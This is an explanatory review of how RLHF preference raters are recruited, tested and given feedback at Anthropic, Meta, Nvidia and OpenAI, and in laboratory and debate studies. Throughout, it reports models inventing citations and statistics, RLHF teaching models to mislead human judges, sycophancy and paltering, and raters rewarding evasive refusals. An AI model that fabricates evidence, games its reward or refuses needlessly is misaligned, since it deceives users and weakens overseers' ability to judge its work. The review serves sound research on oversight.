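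A rater can spot a false claim to be human, such as "my son Cody", without looking anything up, so these claims help to separate this explanation from the effort of checking. *SEAL* (2024) labelled the features of about 160,000 pairs in Anthropic's released data. The chosen answers were slightly more often honest than the rejected ones (96.3% against 93.5%), but they were also more often human-like (4.1% against 3.0%). If those human-like answers included many invented families, raters were overlooking an obvious fault. But the label may also cover expressions of sympathy, which the instructions allowed.

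Later studies show that readers differ a great deal in how they treat citations. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses votes on chat models that search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations, and citations irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much as those that supported it (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

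Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, which came from 102 researchers with access to the cited sources. These judges slightly preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but had fewer citations overall. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges who had or were studying for doctorates also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Subject knowledge, interest in the question and ease of checking could each explain the contrast with Search Arena, but all three are different from months of practice at rating.

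**The rater may have become used to invented links.** If so, the same person should have marked them down at first and later stopped. Bai and colleagues report nothing about individual raters over time, and outsiders cannot track raters in the public files because, according to Anthropic's description, each line holds only a chosen text and a rejected one. The helpfulness data comes in three batches that roughly follow the order of collection, but the models changed from batch to batch, so a rising preference for links could come from changes in the models rather than in the raters.

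The published evidence doesn't rule out any of these four explanations. Habituation is the least supported, because it would require raters to have once noticed dead links, and nothing in the paper suggests that they did. The researchers' own low expectations fit better with raters who rarely checked.

Practice may also have taught raters little about links. A rater who never clicks a link does not find out that it is dead, and Anthropic had no regular system of test items that would have shown raters what they missed. The objections to reference labels don't really apply here, because whether a link works doesn't depend on how unusual the conversation is. Anthropic could have included a few answers with known fake links and told raters afterwards which ones they had missed.

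Rewarding unchecked links could have lasting effects on a model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared openly available models before and after post-training, the stage that includes learning from preferences. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A scoring model given only surface features of the citations, not whether the works existed, rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. This shows that a judge who never checks citations would favour the models that fabricate more. It does not prove that such judges caused the fabrication, and Naboulsi notes that ordinary training to follow instructions could produce the same pattern.

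### What the researchers thought experience had changed

Bai and colleagues thought the quality of their raters had probably improved during the project. They also noted that the group had changed, so the improvement could have come from better recruits and the removal of weak raters rather than from anyone learning. In the last phase, Anthropic retrained its models about once a week on fresh comparisons. Better raters may explain some of the apparent benefit, which was one of the paper's main results.

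Anthropic discouraged repetition, and the researchers suspected that raters who had done the task many times moved on to more esoteric conversations. It is harder to choose between responses on difficult subjects, so an experienced rater could agree with researchers less often than a newcomer without having become a worse judge.

The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on conversations with the earliest models, 70% on the next batch and 67% on the last. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. A rater whose skill stayed the same would probably have looked less consistent by the end.

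The researchers also suggested that raters' expectations might have shifted. When Anthropic compared some of its weaker models again, the gaps between them were smaller than in an earlier study. The researchers thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text. But the raters had recently been talking mostly to better models, so they may have found all the weaker ones disappointing and seen less difference between them. Such a change in standards would not show whether the raters had become better or worse at catching errors.

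Some errors were too subtle for even an attentive rater to notice. When asked where the word "gaol" comes from, one of the trained models gave a fluent account with Old French and Medieval Latin roots. Bai and colleagues say the answer contains subtle mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. They warn that once errors are this subtle, human feedback no longer penalises them properly.

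The researchers said that tens or hundreds of hours with the models had made them better at exposing faults. They knew which questions to ask, and they got one model to insist that five is greater than seven. Provoking an obvious error takes a different skill from noticing a hidden one in an answer to an ordinary question.

Anthropic's earlier red-team raters had chosen the more harmful answer, and a flat refusal is rarely harmful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's next project, concluded that this had probably filled the data with preferences for evasive answers. For new tests of their models, the researchers told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. In those tests, the model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over the model trained only to be helpful than it had before. The researchers credit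 the new instructions, but they had also switched from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to raters from Surge AI, so the effect of the instructions cannot be fully separated from the effect of the new raters.

For training, the same project replaced the human harmlessness comparisons with ones made by a language model. It kept about 135,000 human helpfulness comparisons from the earlier period, presumably including some in which raters favoured responses with dead links.

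## Llama 2 and later pipelines: entrance tests, weekly batches and what has come out since

Meta described its entrance tests for raters in more detail than OpenAI or Anthropic had. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) covers chat models that Meta released for anyone to download. Meta collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons, about twelve times as many as Anthropic collected for its helpfulness task. It also trained its reward models partly on Anthropic's public data, so a blind spot among Anthropic's raters, such as favoring answers with dead links, could affect Meta's models too.

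Many of the researchers had wanted to rely on example answers written by people. They stopped at 27,540 examples, after looking closely at 180 of them and finding that the model's own answers were often as good. Having people compare answers seemed a better use of their time. The researchers argue that people can judge work they could not produce, as someone who can't paint can still criticise a painting. That is more convincing for style than for facts. A rater may recognise a dull poem without being able to write a better one, but needs the facts to notice that an answer is wrong to say boiled eggs keep for four weeks.

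### One question at a time

Each rater wrote a prompt and saw two answers from different versions of the model, usually generated with different randomness settings. The rater picked one and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Raters could not declare a tie, so even those with no preference had to choose.

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately, with different guidelines for each. In the helpfulness task, a good answer fulfilled the request and provided the information the user wanted. In the safety task, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and then chose the safer answer, whereas Anthropic's early red-team raters had chosen the more harmful one.

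This spared Meta's raters the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that OpenAI's raters had to make, first in one direction and then in the other. No rater had to decide whether clear bomb-making instructions were better than a refusal. Meta made that decision later, in code. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used the safety score whenever a prompt carried a safety tag or the safety score fell below 0.15. So a written rule for settling trade-offs can shape a model even if no rater has read it.

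In the safety task, raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta left out any comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, assuming that people prefer safer answers. Of the comparisons it kept, 18% had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe alternative, 47% had two safe answers, and 35% had two unsafe ones. Meta does not report how many comparisons it left out, though that number would have shown how often raters departed from the guidelines.

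### The instructions Meta printed were for writers

The paper's appendix on annotation includes instructions for writing answers but none for comparing them. Meta asked writers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first where a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. It told them to avoid content such as anything that enabled crime or danger, abused the user, or was sexually explicit. When answering a risky prompt, writers were supposed to deal with any immediate safety concern, explain the risks and then add further information if possible. Meta revised the safety guidelines as it identified new risks.

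Raters in the comparison task chose "based on provided criteria", but the paper gives only the short definition of helpfulness above, which does not mention accuracy. The full criteria may have covered accuracy, since Meta wanted truthful answers from its writers, but readers can't tell whether raters had to check facts or what they were supposed to do about claims they couldn't verify.

The quality review has a similar gap. Experienced content managers approved an item only if it fitted the earlier conversation, followed the prompt, contained no writing errors and avoided the forbidden categories. They could correct small problems themselves, but they rejected answers that needed major changes and wrote feedback on how to improve them. None of the four conditions is a fact check, so the fluent, polite but wrong egg answer from the first section could have met them all. The conditions also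 suit written answers better than choices between two model outputs, and the paper does not describe a separate review of comparisons.

### Four entrance tests

| Test | What candidates did | Length | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | Three timed parts, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | Questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers, writing two answers | 42 questions | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
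| 3 | Grading answers, and ranking different answers to the same prompt | 31 questions | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Writing answers | At least 6 prompts from a choice of 18 | An average above 4 |

Meta used these tests to choose people for its "different data collection tasks". At least some preference raters probably took them, since the appendix covers both writing and comparing answers, and two of the tests include ranking. But Touvron and colleagues do not say that everyone who compared answers had to pass all four tests, and the last would be an odd requirement for someone who never wrote answers.

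The third test is closest to a rater's actual work. To pass, a candidate had to match Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%), well above the soft cut-off of 75% that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Meta's questions were probably fairly clear-cut. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other on only 73% of summary comparisons. If Meta's questions had all been two-way choices that were as hard to agree on, a candidate who matched the team 73% of the time would have passed about one time in twenty.

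Passing therefore shows that a candidate judged clear differences between answers as Meta's staff did. It is weaker evidence of how the candidate would judge close calls, which became a larger share of the work over time. As with OpenAI's screening, a candidate could also pass by sharing the staff's blind spots.

The paper says people who averaged above 4 on the final test had "passed the training", but the appendix describes only tests. It does not mention lessons or say whether candidates found out which questions they got wrong and why.

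### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew rapidly.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average length of an answer | Average length of the conversation, including the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 tokens | 547 tokens |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 tokens | 662 tokens |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 tokens | 1,008 tokens |

The last seven batches contain 80% of the data. Touvron and colleagues say this is because Meta kept adding raters, and raters worked more efficiently as they became familiar with the task.

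This is one of the few statements by a developer about how practice affects raters, and it concerns speed. The raters got faster while the text they read got longer. They may have learned to find faults without studying every sentence, or they may equally have begun to skim. Meta could have compared raters' accuracy in their first and last weeks on items with known answers, but the paper reports no such test.

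The model also kept changing. A reward model quickly becomes less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, so Meta collected fresh comparisons with its latest models before each new round of training. It trained five RLHF versions, so a rater who stayed for all 14 weeks would have seen a new one about every three weeks on average. Some faults appeared only in certain versions. The third, for example, was worse at writing rhymes than earlier ones, so Meta brought good answers from all the previous versions back into training. Some of what raters had learned about the model's faults would therefore soon have been out of date, and they would have had less time to get used to any fault specific to one version.

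No rater can have spent much more than three months on this dataset if the weekly batches ran without a break, and many must have joined late. The Llama 2 paper does not report how many preference raters there were or how long they stayed, so we cannot calculate even rough averages, as we can for InstructGPT.

### Why did raters become less sure?

A chart in the appendix shows how raters' use of the four preference levels changed from batch to batch. The share of "negligibly better or unsure" judgments rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" judgments fell. The researchers attribute this to better models, because it is hard to choose between two equally good answers.

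The researchers have some independent evidence for this. Training steadily removed the worst answers, so a rater was less likely to see a good answer beside a terrible one. When the researchers generated 25 answers to each of ten factual prompts, they also found that the model tended to repeat itself after RLHF, even at settings meant to produce variety. Answers to creative prompts stayed more diverse. A rater who sees nearly the same answer twice is right to be unsure, even if both contain the same mistake, but then the comparison cannot teach the reward model to avoid that mistake.

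Anthropic's experience points the same way, since its reward model also found raters' choices harder to predict on conversations with later models.

However, several other things changed between the first batch and the last. Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. It also paired each new model's answers with the previous model's, so if later updates made smaller changes, the two answers would have become harder to tell apart, whatever their quality.

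Raters may also have become more cautious. Someone who chose "better" in the first week might choose "slightly better" for an identical pair in the tenth, perhaps after seeing how often a confident first impression turned out to be wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Raters from the supplier Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those from Translated clustered around the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgments. But the two groups worked on different material, and the prompts given to Translated's raters may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers. If a supplier's training can affect how firmly people express a preference, a change of suppliers or advice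 during the Llama 2 project could also have affected the ratings. Meta used more than one annotation platform, and the Llama 2 paper does not break the ratings down by supplier.

The more worrying possibility is that raters stopped noticing differences. Suppose two answers are identical except that one includes an invented statistic. In the first week, a rater might mark the other answer as significantly better. By the tenth week, the rater may have seen so many invented statistics that this one no longer stands out, and so choose "unsure". In the data, this looks the same as an honest judgment that the answers are equally good.

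The growing uncertainty could even come from less experience. Meta was adding raters throughout, so the later batches may have included many newcomers who hedged because they didn't yet know what the company wanted.

The reward model's results help a little in choosing between these explanations. On test comparisons for helpfulness, it predicted 80.7% of the choices that raters had marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better or unsure", where guessing would give 50%. If raters had only become more cautious, they would still have picked the better answer, and the reward model should have predicted those hesitant choices more accurately. This is evidence against caution as the whole explanation, but it is weak because the figures combine all the batches. They also can't distinguish real ties from differences that raters missed, since a rater who misses the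 only difference between two answers also chooses more or less at random.

Raters new to the project could have helped show whether the answers or the original raters had changed, by rating pairs from early and late batches in mixed order. If they also found the late answers hard to tell apart, the cause would lie in the answers. The paper does not report such a check. Meta's explanation is still the most likely main cause, because there is separate evidence that the answers became more alike and none that these raters had stopped seeing differences. The chart is poor evidence for habituation, but it doesn't rule it out.

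Meta recorded how strongly raters preferred an answer and used this in training. When a rater marked an answer "significantly better", Meta trained the reward model to put a wider gap between the two answers' scores than for "slightly better". For "negligibly better" it added no extra gap. So if raters chose milder labels for the same fault, the reward model would learn a weaker penalty for it. The method improved the reward model's accuracy by only about half a percentage point, which suggests that this effect was modest.

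### Llama 3: edited answers and feedback

Meta kept the same basic procedure for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), raters again compared answers from two different models and used four levels of preference, the lowest now called "marginally better". The team ran six rounds of training and collected new comparisons in each.

The main addition was an editing step. After choosing an answer, raters could improve it by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix, so for some prompts Meta had three ranked answers, with the edited one at the top. When both original answers are wrong, an ordinary comparison teaches the model to produce more like the less bad one. With editing, a rater who knows the subject can supply a correct answer that ranks above both, but one who doesn't may only polish the prose of a wrong answer, and the reward model will then learn to rank that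 polished version above both originals.

Edits also show what a rater noticed. A rater who deletes a made-up statistic almost certainly noticed the problem, but one who only chooses between answers could be going by tone, length or facts. Meta has not published an analysis of the edits, so it is unknown whether raters corrected more factual errors as they gained experience or spent more of their effort on style.

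The Llama 3 team says it assessed the data and gave raters "systematic, actionable feedback". The only example in that passage is that the team made prompts more complex as the model improved, to find its weaknesses. More complex prompts would help raters provoke errors, but not necessarily notice them. The team may also have told raters about false claims they had missed, but the paper does not report this. Its account of the comparisons also does not state how often raters received feedback or whether their judgments improved afterwards.

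Meta also stopped training on uncertain judgments. It dropped the extra score gaps and kept only comparisons that raters had marked "better" or "significantly better". This offers some protection if raters get used to a fault. When the fault is the only difference between two answers, a rater who no longer notices it will probably mark the pair as close, and Meta will discard the comparison. More of the remaining comparisons will then come from raters who still notice the fault. But the rule doesn't remove confident mistakes. Someone impressed by the storage tests in the egg example would mark the wrong answer "significantly better", and Meta would keep that judgment.

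The Llama 3 team used all the comparisons to train its reward model, which then selected good answers for the chat model to imitate. The team also trained the chat model directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimization. For this it used mainly the latest batches, so that the training answers would be similar to those the current model would write. The final model therefore depends heavily on how raters judge late in the project. It benefits if their judgment improves with experience, but if their judgment gets worse, the earlier ratings do less to compensate.

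In early rounds, Meta's team found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in its training data, most of which models had written. It used simple rules to remove or rebalance them instead of relying only on raters. A program can still count "I'm sorry" accurately after months, when a rater might have stopped noticing the phrase. Such rules are harder to apply to a false claim in an unremarkable sentence.

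### HelpSteer3-Preference: many raters, written reasons

Wang and colleagues published their rater guidelines with the data, which makes their project easier to examine than either of Meta's. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons covering general questions, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair independently. They chose from six levels of preference, or marked neither answer as valid, and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words.

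More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part in Nvidia's project. Nvidia required a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the language tasks. In its guidelines, it told raters to penalise answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments and followed established conventions.

Nvidia also encouraged raters to search the internet, for instance to check facts, and prohibited them from using language models. A rater who didn't know how long boiled eggs keep could therefore look it up. The excerpt of OpenAI's InstructGPT instructions did not mention searching. The dataset paper does not measure how often Nvidia's raters searched, and those in a hurry are unlikely to have done it much. Having to write a reason may encourage raters to check, because "it cites a study" is a weak reason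 if the rater hasn't looked for the study.

The ban on language models was a response to their use as raters, which had become common. Wang and colleagues note that two 2023 datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of human raters. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it, and human raters who asked it for advice could pick up that bias.

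For HelpSteer (2023), an earlier dataset in the same series, prospective raters had to pass a training course with practice assignments before they could join. Nvidia added the course at the same time as more detailed guidelines, worked examples and manual reviews, so any of these changes could be responsible if the ratings were better than those in older datasets.

The average HelpSteer3 rater had little chance to gain experience on the project. Each published pair received three to five judgments, which works out to about 20 to 30 per rater, not counting the pairs that Nvidia discarded. Anthropic's most active raters had probably made several thousand each. Some of Nvidia's raters, especially those who came through Scale AI, may have had long careers on other projects. But spreading the work across so many people makes the dataset depend less on what any one of them learns or stops noticing.

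The result depends more on what most raters notice. To remove careless ratings, Nvidia kept only the three judgments that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair of answers if even those were far apart. Suppose five people judge the egg answers. Four prefer the one that mentions storage tests, but the fifth searches for the tests, finds nothing, and marks the other answer as much better. Nvidia's rule drops the fifth rating as an outlier, along with one of the others, and records a firm preference for the wrong answer. The fifth rater could have prevented this only by marking that neither answer was valid, because one such vote removes the pair.

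This is also why the dataset's high agreement score, 0.89 out of a possible 1, is weak evidence of accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the score to removing outliers and disputed pairs, recruiting strictly and dismissing weak raters. The published score does not show how much each measure contributed.

### Project Lily: leaked instructions from OpenAI

The most recent evidence about OpenAI's instructions to raters comes from leaked internal documents, which 404 Media described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). According to the documents, hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, then rate and criticise its replies. The aims include making the chatbot less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the facts) and stopping it from describing itself as if it were human.

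Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) gives more detail from 404 Media's reporting. It is a second-hand account of leaked material, so its wording of the rules may not be exact. Contractors check whether a reply answers the prompt, and look for condescension, emojis, flattery and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Anthropic had objected to "my son Cody" on similar grounds in its longer instructions.

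When checking accuracy, however, the contractors flag only obvious mistakes. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check facts more thoroughly, which seems plausible but is unconfirmed.

Signs that a machine wrote an answer matter more under these rules than in ordinary comparisons. OpenAI wants less machine-sounding prose, so contractors who get better at spotting it are getting better at their job, but not necessarily at catching errors. Under the reported rules, the wrong egg answer would probably lose marks for opening with "Great question!" Without that opening, it could pass unless the contractor knew enough about eggs to notice the error.

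Habituation would also be especially harmful in this kind of work, because whether a reply contains too much "AI-speak" depends largely on how it strikes the reader, and these readers see ChatGPT's prose all day. A false statement can still be looked up, however often a rater has seen it. One contractor described the work to 404 Media as "very rote". The reporting does not cover how long contractors stay, how OpenAI trains them, or whether it compares their sense of what sounds excessive with that of new readers.

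Using real conversations solves a problem Anthropic had struggled with, since contractors can't improve their scores by asking easy questions. But contractors then judge answers to questions somebody else asked, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's raters wrote their own prompts and so at least knew what they wanted to find out. Project Lily's contractors reportedly see a summary of the user's earlier prompts and interests, which may help them guess what the user wanted and tell when ChatGPT is merely repeating the user's views.

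According to Tech Times UK, one contractor complained that the rules changed constantly and often contradicted each other. Under those conditions, an experienced rater may know how the team has resolved past contradictions, but may also keep applying a rule that OpenAI has since dropped, while a newcomer has only the current version to follow.

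## What participants in laboratory studies are told, and how far this differs from paid rating work

The main laboratory evidence that RLHF can make a model better at fooling people comes from experiments Wen and colleagues published in 2024. Their participants had a simpler job than most of the raters described so far. They saw one answer at a time and decided whether it was correct, so they never had to weigh accuracy against friendliness, safety or style.

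### Ten practice items

In the reading task, participants got a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also used. All were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming, they hired 20 students who knew Python well. Everyone judged ten practice items while the researchers monitored their choices and written reasons. The researchers then dropped ten of the readers for low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also dropped ten of the programmers for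 gross carelessness or for cheating, such as submitting text that looked like ChatGPT's.

For the reading task, this test was more relevant than the ones OpenAI and Meta used, which mainly measured whether candidates agreed with the companies' staff. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could remove people who accepted wrong ones. Those who stayed should have been somewhat harder to fool than ordinary newcomers.

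The paper shows the on-screen forms but no separate written guidelines, and it does not report whether participants learned which items they had got wrong. Their pay gave them a reason to be accurate. In the reading task, a correct judgment paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. In programming, a fully confident judgment paid $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. Participants who tracked their earnings might have worked out how well they were doing, but not where their reasoning had failed.

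Participants had little time to learn. The study took 150 hours in total, or just over three hours for each of the 45 people in the main experiments. If only one person judged each output, each reader judged roughly 15 to 30 outputs and each programmer about 50.

### How often they approved wrong answers

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests.

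| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became barely more accurate. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of participants, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people do not explain the result.

Some of the wrong answers worked much like the boiled-egg answer. One participant accepted a false claim backed by invented figures and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was less convincing and sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical.

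To check a program, the programmers often looked first for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs, and then wrote a few simple tests. In a pilot, the researchers counted an average of 2.4 tests per program, and they designed the training reward to imitate this. After training, the model made fewer of the obvious errors that participants looked for, and its wrong programs could pass every test a participant wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so participants relied on their tests even more.

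### Doubts about how the model was trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of this came from mistakes in the training set-up. Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that in the reading task the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, so the model usually could not have worked out the answer. The reward models did not see the story at all, so a model trained this way could raise its score only by sounding convincing.

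The critics repeated the training with the general reward, this time using the full story, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Correctness then rose along with the reward. When they withheld the missing text again, the newer model did much worse, but its accuracy still did not fall as its reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning may also have mattered. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward or repeat the human part of the study. In the programming task, the study's code had cut short about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect in that task.

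Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to read it. Hurried raters may work this way, but the paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

The dispute is more about the model than the participants, who did approve more of its wrong answers after it was trained. However, the training had pushed the reading model unusually hard towards bluffing, so the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of what RLHF does to commercial models. It also doesn't show how experienced raters would have judged the same answers. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

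Later work supports parts of the finding. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, the trained model also made more unverified claims and did more "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). This is evidence that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but not evidence about whether practised judges would notice.

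Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people with no practice. Participants judged claims about little-known science and technology before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. When one copy of the model argued for one answer, an arrangement meant to imitate RLHF, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. When two copies argued against each other, it rose from 41% to 58%.

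Each participant in that study judged a single debate, because what people learn from one might affect how they judge the next. For a similar reason, Wen and colleagues never showed anyone the same question twice. Both precautions are sensible, but they limit the kind of experience that a long-serving rater accumulates.

### A checklist and two examples

Other laboratory raters do almost the same work as a developer's raters. In *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), people compared two models' answers to the same instruction and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, wanted to use these choices as a standard for testing automatic judges.

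The researchers recruited through Prolific, a site that supplies participants for research. Candidates had to be native English speakers with a degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier work. Fifty of them took a test of ten pairs, each with one clearly better answer, and needed at least nine correct to pass. The researchers hired 16, who made about 7,000 judgments, or about 440 each. At an average of three minutes per judgment, each person did about 22 hours of work.

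The printed guidelines run to about 500 words. They tell raters not to rush, explain that pay depends on time rather than output, and suggest up to ten minutes for long items. Then come five questions:

1. Does the answer follow the instruction precisely?
2. Is it helpful?
3. Is the language natural, or is it verbose and repetitive?
4. Is it accurate?
5. Which answer do you prefer aesthetically?

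The list does not rank accuracy above helpfulness or anything else, unlike OpenAI's evaluation rules for InstructGPT. The accuracy question includes a warning that models often make up information, but the guidelines contain no instruction to look things up. They give an example of an inaccurate answer, a claim that Donald Trump is the current US president. That claim became true again in January 2025, and from then on a rater who followed the old page literally would have marked down a correct answer.

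The two worked examples have problems as well. In one, raters compare two answers to the question of what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The preferred answer is "an assault rifle", and the guidelines describe the other, a long paragraph of background, as too verbose. The explanation does not mention that the paragraph also calls the weapon semi-automatic, although an AK-47 can fire automatically too. In the other example, the average of five numbers is 4.8, and the rater must choose between 5 and 4.75. The guidelines correctly tell raters to pick the second answer, but the explanation gives 4.75 as the first. Lyu and colleagues corrected this error when they adapted the page into a prompt for their automatic judges, so the models got clearer instructions than the human raters.

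A single rater agreed with the majority of the other three on 67% of the pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer would have matched the majority 53% of the time, and always choosing the longer one 43%. These raters slightly favoured shorter answers, whereas OpenAI's summarization raters had favoured longer summaries. The rifle example may have encouraged this, but Lyu and colleagues did not collect the same choices under different guidelines, so the raters may have preferred shorter answers anyway.

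### Judges who practised for months

Experiments on AI debate come closest to a long stint of paid rating. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two debaters who had the full text argued for different answers and could quote short passages. In a variation called consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The experts were people in most sessions and GPT-4 in the rest.

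The 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023, and each person judged about 22 on average. Most also took turns as debaters, so they knew from experience how someone defends a wrong answer.

The judges got more feedback than any of the developers' raters are known to have received. They saw the correct answer after every session, a leaderboard ranked them, and everyone filled in a form about what had gone right or wrong. The researchers also held regular meetings to go over failed debates. The advice from those meetings was to be wary when GPT-4 offered few quotations or ones that had little to do with its argument, and to ask it about the other answer, because its reply often revealed that it was arguing for the wrong one.

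Judges caught GPT-4 87% of the time when it argued alone for a wrong answer, compared with 60% for dishonest human experts. But they also rejected 26% of GPT-4's correct answers, compared with about 12% of the human experts' (estimated from their overall accuracy of 74% with those experts). So the judges were more suspicious of GPT-4, whether or not they were also better at telling when it was wrong. The researchers stress that GPT-4 was bad at lying.

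Judges still made basic mistakes after months of practice. In 38% of the human debates they got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they had decided after a single round. They also remained overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. Michael and colleagues do not report whether individual judges improved over time, and it would be hard to tell from their data because consultancy began only in June, GPT-4 joined in July, and participants came and went throughout.

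*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger study, whose judges had no special background in debating. The researchers recruited 30 people through the annotation company Pareto and kept 21 after a training phase. They selected on agreement between judges and the quality of written explanations, and deliberately ignored whether candidates were right, because nobody would have an answer key when supervising a model that knows more than people do. That makes the screening more like a developer's. The judging took over 1,000 hours, or perhaps nearly 50 for each person who stayed. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

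Many studies fall between these extremes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants from Prolific judged claims about COVID-19, completing an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates.

### Pipelines and studies side by side

The figures per person in this table are averages worked out from published totals, so some individuals will have done far more or less.

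| Project | Length of instructions | Entrance test | Practice items | Feedback | Contact with researchers | Items per person | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Detailed, covering six qualities | Speed and agreement with researchers | Yes, number not reported | Reasons given on some practice items, then regular feedback | Chat room, office hours, some video calls | About 800 comparisons | Not reported |
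| OpenAI, InstructGPT | Detailed, excerpt printed | Four criteria | Not reported | Some, details not reported | Chat room | About 830 prompts | Not reported |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | Basic pop-up, with a longer page linked | Light check, mainly of writing | Not reported | General guidance, no regular scoring | Daily on Slack for regulars | About 4,700 comparisons for the 20 most active | Not reported |
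| Meta, Llama 2 | Not published for comparisons | Up to four tests | Not reported | Comments on rejected work | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, 14 weekly batches in all |
| Wen and colleagues | On-screen form, no guidelines printed | Performance on practice items | 10 | Not reported | Researchers monitored practice | About 15–30 reading or 50 programming items | About three hours |
| Lyu and colleagues | About 500 words | 9 out of 10 easy pairs | Two worked examples | Not reported | Not reported | About 440 comparisons | About 22 hours |
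| Michael and colleagues | Rules and tips, length not reported | Not reported | Pilot sessions, number not reported | Correct answer after every session | Regular meetings, with researchers also taking part | About 22 sessions as judge | Up to seven months |

Written instructions give little support to a division between untrained students in laboratory studies and experienced professionals in paid rating work. Anthropic's raters began with only a pop-up of basic instructions, while the HREF raters got a full page with examples. Anthropic also had a longer page that warned raters about invented websites and statistics, but Michael and colleagues taught their judges what to look for too.

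In the debate study, at least, judges got better feedback than paid raters do, because the researchers had an answer key and could show a judge every mistake. Developers have no such key for most prompts, so their feedback to raters is only as useful as their staff's judgment.

The clearer differences are in selection, repetition and contact. Developers keep selecting raters after the entrance test. OpenAI kept its better summarization raters and dismissed the weakest, and Anthropic built up a group of regular raters whose writing it liked. In laboratory studies, researchers usually choose participants once and keep the same group, because replacing people midway would make the results harder to interpret.

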